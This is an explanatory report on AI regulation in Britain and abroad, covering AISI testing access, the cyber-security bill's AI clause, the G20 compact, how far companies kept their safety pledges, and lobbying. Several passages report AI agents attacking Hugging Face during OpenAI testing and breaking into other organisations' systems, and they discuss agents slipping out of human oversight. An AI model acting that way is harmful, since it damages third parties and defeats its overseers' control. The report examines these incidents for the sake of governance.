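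Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to separate requirements in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Clegg's objection has some merit. If twenty governments each wanted a month with a model, the developer would have to give them all access at once or delay the release by more than a year. The final version may also be ready only shortly before launch, especially when a rival is about to release something.

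These are good reasons to agree a timetable and to let governments share results, but they do not explain why companies endorsed pre-release testing in November without settling such questions. Still, it is hard to say that any company broke its word, because "priority" access could come after launch and the Bletchley statement set no date by which testing had to start.

Access improved later in 2024. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June. AISI and its US counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding, which normally create no legal obligations, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This record is the best evidence for the voluntary approach in Britain, because officials gained experience of testing models without Parliament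 passing a law.

The 2023 texts didn't address the risk that another government could block AISI's access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October 2026 that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* confirms that AISI is again receiving major US models before their release.

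On the fifth test, a foreign government can cancel British access even when the company and AISI both want it to continue. A British statute would only partly solve this. It would stop a company from withdrawing for its own convenience, but if Britain ordered a US developer to provide a model and the US government ordered the developer to withhold it, the developer would probably obey the US government. It might then keep the model out of Britain altogether.

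### The promised AI bill

In February 2024, Sunak's government said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better. Labour went further in its manifesto that June, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election in July. Two weeks later, in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Their list of bills included one on cyber-security but none on AI.

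Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the clearest account of the plan in November 2024. He said a bill the following year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers. Codifying the agreements would have been simple, since the companies had already endorsed the practice and some were following it. In cases like those of April 2024, a company that launched a model without giving AISI access might then have faced a penalty rather than just a critical article.

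The bill did not appear in 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers were holding it back, partly to align with the new Trump administration. That month Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. By June the paper was reporting a further delay of at least a year, while ministers worked on a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Adding copyright made the task harder, because the dispute over it between AI companies and the creative industries was already holding up other legislation.

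Ministers' answers in the House of Lords became vaguer. On 22 January 2026 a peer asked for a timetable for the promised law on the most advanced systems. The minister replied that the government was taking a "proportionate, context-based approach" in which existing regulators apply principles such as safety, fairness and transparency (Westminster Brief transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*). That is very close to the approach in the Conservative white paper of March 2023. When AI legislation came up again on 16 July, the minister offered a bill on regulation for growth and praised AISI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the Guardian reported that work on compulsory pre-release tests had lapsed.

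Narayan sounded more willing to act in his October speech. He said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that little of this was definite. The government would consider stronger protections and explore changes to its cyber bill, but she found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The minister's statement to developers was only advice, since no rule aimed at frontier AI barred them from releasing such a system.

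### The AI clause in the cyber-security bill

A week after that speech, the government did ask Parliament for a new power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), ministers introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, and it went to the Lords the next day without the AI clause.

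The bill changed a lot there. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and another 48 from Lord Holmes, a peer who has long worked on AI regulation. It connects the interest in AI to an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October.

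Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026) gave the broadest reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests, and punish those that refuse. She explained that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model.

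Other accounts are narrower. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a power to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Miller's *Cyber security* says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller considers this too weak, because a near miss is often the best warning of a later accident.

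Neither commentator is neutral. Smith worries that regulation could slow British access to new models, and Miller's company monitors AI agents. If Miller is right, officials could investigate a model after it had contributed to an incident, but the clause would not provide the compulsory testing before release that Labour had planned. On Smith's reading, ministers might be able to order such tests, at least for models that essential services rely on. Ministers have not said which reading is correct. According to Miller, when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

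On either reading, the clause would not create detailed duties by itself. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to consult industry and then write secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. Companies will therefore have another chance to influence which models and incidents the rules cover. If developers come fully within the bill, they could face large fines. As introduced, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 4% is $800 million.

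None of this is in force. The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated the bill again in late November 2026 because both Houses must agree on the same text. On 1 December the Prime Minister's Office still said the government "will pass" the bill, and that the government would table a further amendment committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Once both Houses agree, the bill needs royal assent, and ministers have to write the regulations.

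The main argument against the clause is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has an AI Act. The higher EU figure suggests that regulation may delay or prevent some releases. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps including data-protection law or a habit of launching in Britain and the EU together. Narayan draws the opposite conclusion from Britain's dependence, arguing in October that a state without meaningful control over the technologies it relies on cannot give its citizens control over them either.

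Some members of Parliament wanted to go further than the government. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers, which resembled part of Kyle's 2024 plan. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber-resilience, which the government was resisting, according to Mondaq.

Others proposed an emergency "kill switch". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which eleven MPs supported. It would have let a minister shut down an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The government did not endorse Sobel's amendment, and it rejected a later one from Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*,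 the government said that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad.

That answer is fair for models running in other countries. It is less convincing for a data centre in Britain, where a minister with the right legal power could order the operator to cut the electricity. TechRadar's commentary makes a better objection, which is that the known incidents came from badly configured tests, and that companies could have limited them by controlling which networks and passwords an agent could reach.

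### Burnham's calls and the Manchester Compact

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the Financial Times described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He called Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November and planned to speak to Altman in the following days. Officials said he asked the two men, among other things, what governments should be doing, but did not report their answers or announce any promise by either company.

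Two days after the calls, Burnham told MPs that, based on his conversations with AISI and the company leaders, AI development might be approaching a point where it involved few humans or none. He also read out parts of a letter from AISI. In the passages reported in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI officials wrote that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Burnham had AISI publish the letter, so outsiders could read the government's expert advice as well as the companies' claims.

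The company leaders deserve at most part of the credit for Burnham's change of mind. A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, attributes the shift to the attack and the AISI letter, and criticises Burnham for taking so long.

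Burnham's main proposal is the Manchester Compact, his planned G20 agreement. He is due to host the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" that the agreement should contain:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
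- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the second and third guardrails resemble duties that a company could keep or break. "Quickly" would need a specific deadline, like the 24 hours in the cyber bill. Independent experts would need a right to see models and records, or they would be in the same position as AISI in April 2024. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee the first guardrail, and nobody could prosecute a company for failing to make the public confident.

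AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026, and those details could supply some of the missing precision. The fourth test is harder to meet, because G20 leaders agree their texts by consensus and the results are political statements that no court can enforce. A country that signed the compact would still have to pass its own law to bind a developer. For Britain, that would mean a frontier AI bill like the one Labour promised in 2024, or regulations under the cyber bill that go much further than the narrower accounts of its AI clause suggest.

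Burnham committed another £500 million in the Budget for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, defending against cyber-attacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also set up and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI. More money can help AISI test more of the models that companies choose to provide, but it doesn't give the institute a right to access the others.

### The Dumfries House Principles

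The companies did sign a text in Britain that week, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. His guests had started negotiating the principles after their September meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Liam Booth-Smith, who had been Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak met Amodei in 2023, represented Anthropic at the palace.

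Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse considered it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. By the five tests they do not, because they have no known penalty or enforcer and their reported wording is too general for an outsider to show that a company has broken them.

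The most concrete line The National quotes is that developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It does not specify each side's share, which they would argue about after an accident. An injured person would have to rely on negligence law, under which English courts already consider whether harm was foreseeable, as they could have done before the companies signed.

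## Have the companies kept their voluntary promises?

The largest AI developers have published evidence that they kept most of their 2023 promises to the White House, while most of the other signatories have published evidence for less than half. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that made later promises linked to the May 2024 Seoul summit had published the safety frameworks they promised. Outsiders can rarely prove that a company broke its word, because the promises leave so much for the company to decide. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had announced a penalty for breaking any of these promises.

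### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments, looking for evidence on all sixteen signatories. They used 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting part of the commitments. For each question, a company got one point if its own public documents, available by 31 December 2024, showed that it did what the quotation describes, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

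OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%). It lost points on its programme against insider threats, on describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses, on empowering its safety teams, and on helping the public understand AI. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was about 53%. Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

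| Commitment | Questions | Average | What lies behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their tests covered every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All sixteen earned a point by joining a US government consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |
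| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Labels on AI-made pictures, video and sound | 4 | 92% | Half the companies made no models of this kind, and most of their points came automatically |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
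| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The paper gives two results for model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero in the abstract, but the results section gives an average of 22.9% and the detailed scores show ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which appears among the zeros in the text but has all three points in the detailed scores. Full marks for one company out of sixteen add 6.25 percentage points, which raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9%. With either average, this commitment has the least public evidence behind it.

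The overall average also depends on how many points the researchers divided each commitment into. A company can earn seven points by reporting fully on its model, but only two by paying outsiders to find weaknesses. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls from 53% to 49%.

### What the scores cannot show

A company with excellent security scores zero on model weights if it says nothing about that security, the same as a company with none. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, included a promise to publish information. Some of this silence is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company described each of the three security measures, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

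Other scores are generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company contradicted them elsewhere. They also ignored leaks and press reports, so a newspaper investigation showing that a company had skipped its tests would not have lowered its score.

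Companies judge their own compliance even less strictly. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted these only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not say that it covered its AI systems. Anthropic has done better by keeping a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it, which gives outsiders claims to check.

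The study can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. If they are right, the scores partly reflect which companies were frontier developers in 2023, and those companies had their own reasons to red-team their models. Showing that the pledge made a difference would require comparing each company's conduct before and after it signed, but the study scored each company only once, at the end of 2024.

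Newer rankings cover more than promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks expert reviewers to grade companies on safety in general. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas; OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, with Mistral in last place. These grades suggest that the top two companies of 2024 are still ahead. But a poor grade doesn't show that a company broke a promise, and none of the three failing companies had signed the White House commitments.

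### The Seoul commitments

Mistral and xAI were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without measures to reduce them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

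The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments. Taken literally, it could require a company to abandon a model after spending billions of dollars on it.

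However, each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. Suppose a company's threshold is that a model gives a novice "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. In tests, novices with the model complete 30% more of the steps than novices without it. The company can decide that 30% is not substantial, or that its filters reduce the real figure to an acceptable level. An outsider who disagrees could accuse the company of poor judgement, but would struggle to prove that it broke the commitment.

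The commitment to publish a safety framework is easier to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, names twelve signatories that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR is a research group that tests AI models and helped Anthropic develop the first such framework. Zhang and colleagues also count twelve as of December 2025 and conclude that the other eight companies failed to honour their commitment.

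Of those eight, IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as the kind of document the companies promised. The other six are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Inflection's missing framework matters little because the company had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. The missing frameworks at Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu matter more because these companies have kept releasing capable models, often with weights that anyone can download.

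Some companies published frameworks that initially committed them to little. xAI released a draft on the first day of the French summit, but it applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the company had missed that deadline, and xAI published the final version in August.

Even the finished frameworks are often too vague to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, though this partly reflects a demanding standard, since a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score only 54%. The paper also reports that it was difficult to predict from the texts what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. This is more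 damaging than the low scores, because a framework that nobody can test a company against adds little to the promise to write one.

The thresholds have influenced at least one release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous capability. It therefore strengthened its protection of the model's weights and its defences against jailbreaks, as its framework required for models at that level. Anthropic accepted some burden before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. This is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, although Anthropic made every judgement involved.

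### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 group of large democracies published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven actions largely overlap with the White House commitments, including on testing, security and labels for AI-made content. Companies did not sign it the way they signed the national commitments, so it is harder to accuse any particular company of breaking it.

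Companies can report how they follow the code through a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD published their answers. The scheme resembles the regular disclosure that Wang and colleagues recommend. It helps readers compare companies, but the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and companies can decline to take part.

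### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and within days it let people use the model free of charge. It did not publish a model card at the time. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one, with results on dangerous capabilities, on 28 April.

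In August 2025, sixty British members of Parliament wrote to Demis Hassabis accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time reported. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable.

Google denied breaking any commitment. In April it had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The model did not become generally available until June, so Google published the card earlier than it had said it would. In response to the letter, Google told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous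 checks by AISI and other outside testers.

Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of its promises. The Seoul text calls for public transparency about how companies carry out their commitments, and the White House text includes a promise to report on significant new models, but neither sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google's use of the label "experimental" is harder to defend, because a model can cause the same harm whatever it is called, and people were already using this one. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, users go without the information in the first weeks, when outsiders know least about the model. Google kept, or nearly kept, the literal terms of its promises, but the delay defeated much of their purpose.

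The criticism may have had some effect. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025, though it may have planned to do so anyway. No rule required it to.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause if its ability to build more powerful models grew faster than its ability to make them safe. This was the best-known example of a developer agreeing in advance to stop.

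In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued. The new policy instead relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

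Kaplan's argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the careful one will have less influence over industry practice and regulation. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when a company is under pressure to continue, and the revision removed it for the situation in which that pressure would be greatest.

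Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single step would seem large enough to justify stopping. In these comments, he treated the revision as a sign of a wider failure and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its word.

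Anthropic did not breach its own policy by changing it, because it could always amend the policy, although people who relied on the pledge had good reason to feel misled. The Seoul promise, however, has no exception for a company whose competitors are ahead. Anthropic would break that promise if it developed a model whose risks exceeded its own intolerable threshold, even if it justified doing so by pointing to a competitor. Rewriting the policy did not break the Seoul promise, but it showed how little the promise protects when a company can redefine the thresholds on which the promise depends.

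METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised the text four times since then, issuing versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026, version 3.3 in May, and later version 3.4. Frequent revision can be healthy in a field where the evidence changes quickly, but anyone checking Anthropic's conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

Anthropic later held back some of its work even without the old pledge. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies asked for stricter rules and cited their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. These pauses are evidence that companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a law compelling them. But the pauses were temporary, and each company decided when to begin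 and end its own.

### What can follow a broken promise

Companies that break their voluntary promises have usually faced criticism so far. That depends on someone noticing the breach, which is easy when a model card is missing but very hard when a programme against insider threats is poor. Some states now penalise large developers that depart from their own published safety frameworks. Where no such law applies, anyone seeking a legal remedy has to rely on general rules about misleading statements.

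Investors can sue a company listed on a US stock exchange if it made a materially false statement and they lost money as a result. General expressions of good intent rarely count as such statements. In 2019, a federal appeals court threw out a case against the health insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. Much of the White House text is similarly generic. A commitment to "advancing AI safety research" is hardly a statement of fact that could be false, unlike a claim such as "We tested this model for biological risks before release."

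Shareholders have sued companies over claims about what their AI could do. Apple's shareholders, for example, sued in 2025 over delayed improvements to its Siri assistant. No investor appears to have sued over the White House or Seoul commitments, but that could change as more AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. US law lets buyers of newly listed shares sue over material falsehoods in the registration documents, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A safety claim in those documents therefore carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

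To win a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that it mattered to their decisions. The FTC can win even if no law required the company to make the promise. In 2011, it charged that Google had not followed a voluntary privacy scheme between the United States and the European Union, despite certifying that it did. Google settled and accepted an order on its future conduct. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had violated that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

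That case shows how a voluntary promise can acquire legal force, and why the process is slow. The FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine for a first deception, and large penalties come only if the company then violates the order. In an AI case, it would also be difficult to show that the promise affected customers' decisions. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a safety pledge in Seoul, although a bank or hospital might well rely on a claim about safety testing when it buys an AI service.

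### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior official said the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the inquiry had begun that summer. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems.

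On 14 October, the FTC sent both companies formal demands, each more than fifty pages long, for documents covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

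The inquiry could cover safety promises, since officials with both the marketing materials and the safeguard records can compare a company's claims with its actions. But the FTC has not said publicly that it is investigating breaches of the White House or Seoul commitments. It could also bring a case without relying on any promise, because its power over unfair practices covers substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. By early November the agency had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

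On the day the FTC sent its first demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable users in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

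These lawsuits are the closest US authorities have come to punishing an AI developer for a false assurance about safety. The allegations are unproven and mainly concern what OpenAI told ChatGPT's users, including parents, rather than what it promised governments. A victory for the states would make it riskier to advertise a chatbot as safe for teenagers, but would do much less to enforce promises about red-teaming or risk thresholds, which most of those users have never read.

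## How do AI companies lobby on the rules that would bind them?

AI companies lobby through private meetings, paid lobbyists, written submissions, draft bills and election spending. Several of their leaders have publicly asked for strict rules, but the companies' detailed proposals have sometimes been weaker. For example, a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026 would impose enforceable duties on the company but make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

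### From a meeting to a draft law

A chief executive who meets a president or prime minister can influence a rule before it is written by shaping which problems the government worries about. This influence is hard to trace. For example, two days after his calls with Amodei and Hassabis, Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks. Amodei's principles for legislation, published the same day, also included independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham may have taken the idea from his call with Amodei, but he had also consulted AISI, which does this kind of evaluation.

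AI companies' registered lobbyists meet the people who write and amend the rules. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and White House officials between April and June 2026 to discuss subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the next quarter, OpenAI's lobbyists discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Such protection could help rivals warn each other about dangerous models, but a loosely worded exemption might also cover cooperation that harms customers.

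Companies can also work through trade associations, which argue for the industry without naming any one firm. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wants a single set of national AI rules. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

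In a consultation, a company puts its requests in writing. In March 2025, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the US government in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). It mainly wanted relief from state laws. Outsiders can compare such submissions with what the government later does, which they can't do with a private meeting.

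Companies sometimes go further and hand legislators a complete draft. Congressional offices are small and the subject is technical, so a draft saves them work, and a definition written by a company's lawyers may survive into the final law. A company may also be able to delay a bill it dislikes. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that three senators were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This is weak evidence because Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear from the report whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too lenient.

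### What the lobbying disclosures show

Organisations that lobby the US federal government above a small minimum must report their spending every quarter.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.13 million | $5.3 million | Less than Meta |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
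| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The first column comes from Fortune (2026), except the Nvidia entry, which comes from the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). The second comes from Issue One (2026), which campaigns on money in politics. The third comes from Infobae, except the Meta entry, which comes from Gold (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent more than any other large technology company that quarter.

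Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million, while Meta's fell by about $900,000. Meta and Alphabet also lobby on many other subjects, such as privacy and competition, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI rules.

Even the totals are uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so in the third quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia used a definition from tax law and the other two used the one in lobbying law. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain why the reported total is higher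 than the sum of the three figures. The total may include fees that outside lobbying firms report separately.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company to name the bills and subjects it lobbied on and the agencies or houses of Congress it contacted, but not the officials it contacted or what it asked for. Exame notes that a listed subject does not show whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who sees the president several times a year normally doesn't need to register. Testimony to Congress and answers to published consultations don't count as lobbying contacts. The quarterly totals also exclude donations to think tanks, election spending and lobbying of state governments.

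### The rival political committees

Some of the largest sums go to super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks built around super PACs specialise in AI.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It supports candidates who favour lighter regulation, and it planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026, and Amodei gave $1 million himself. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026),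 relaying an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave its money to a linked non-profit on condition that it not pay for election activities. The condition may make little practical difference if Anthropic's gift frees other donors' money for campaign adverts. Meta has funded separate committees that focus on state elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election. The fiercest contest was in New York's 12th congressional district, where spending for and against Alex Bores reached $21.3 million. Bores had sponsored New York's frontier AI law as a state legislator. Politicians elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety bill might bring a well-funded campaign against them or for them.

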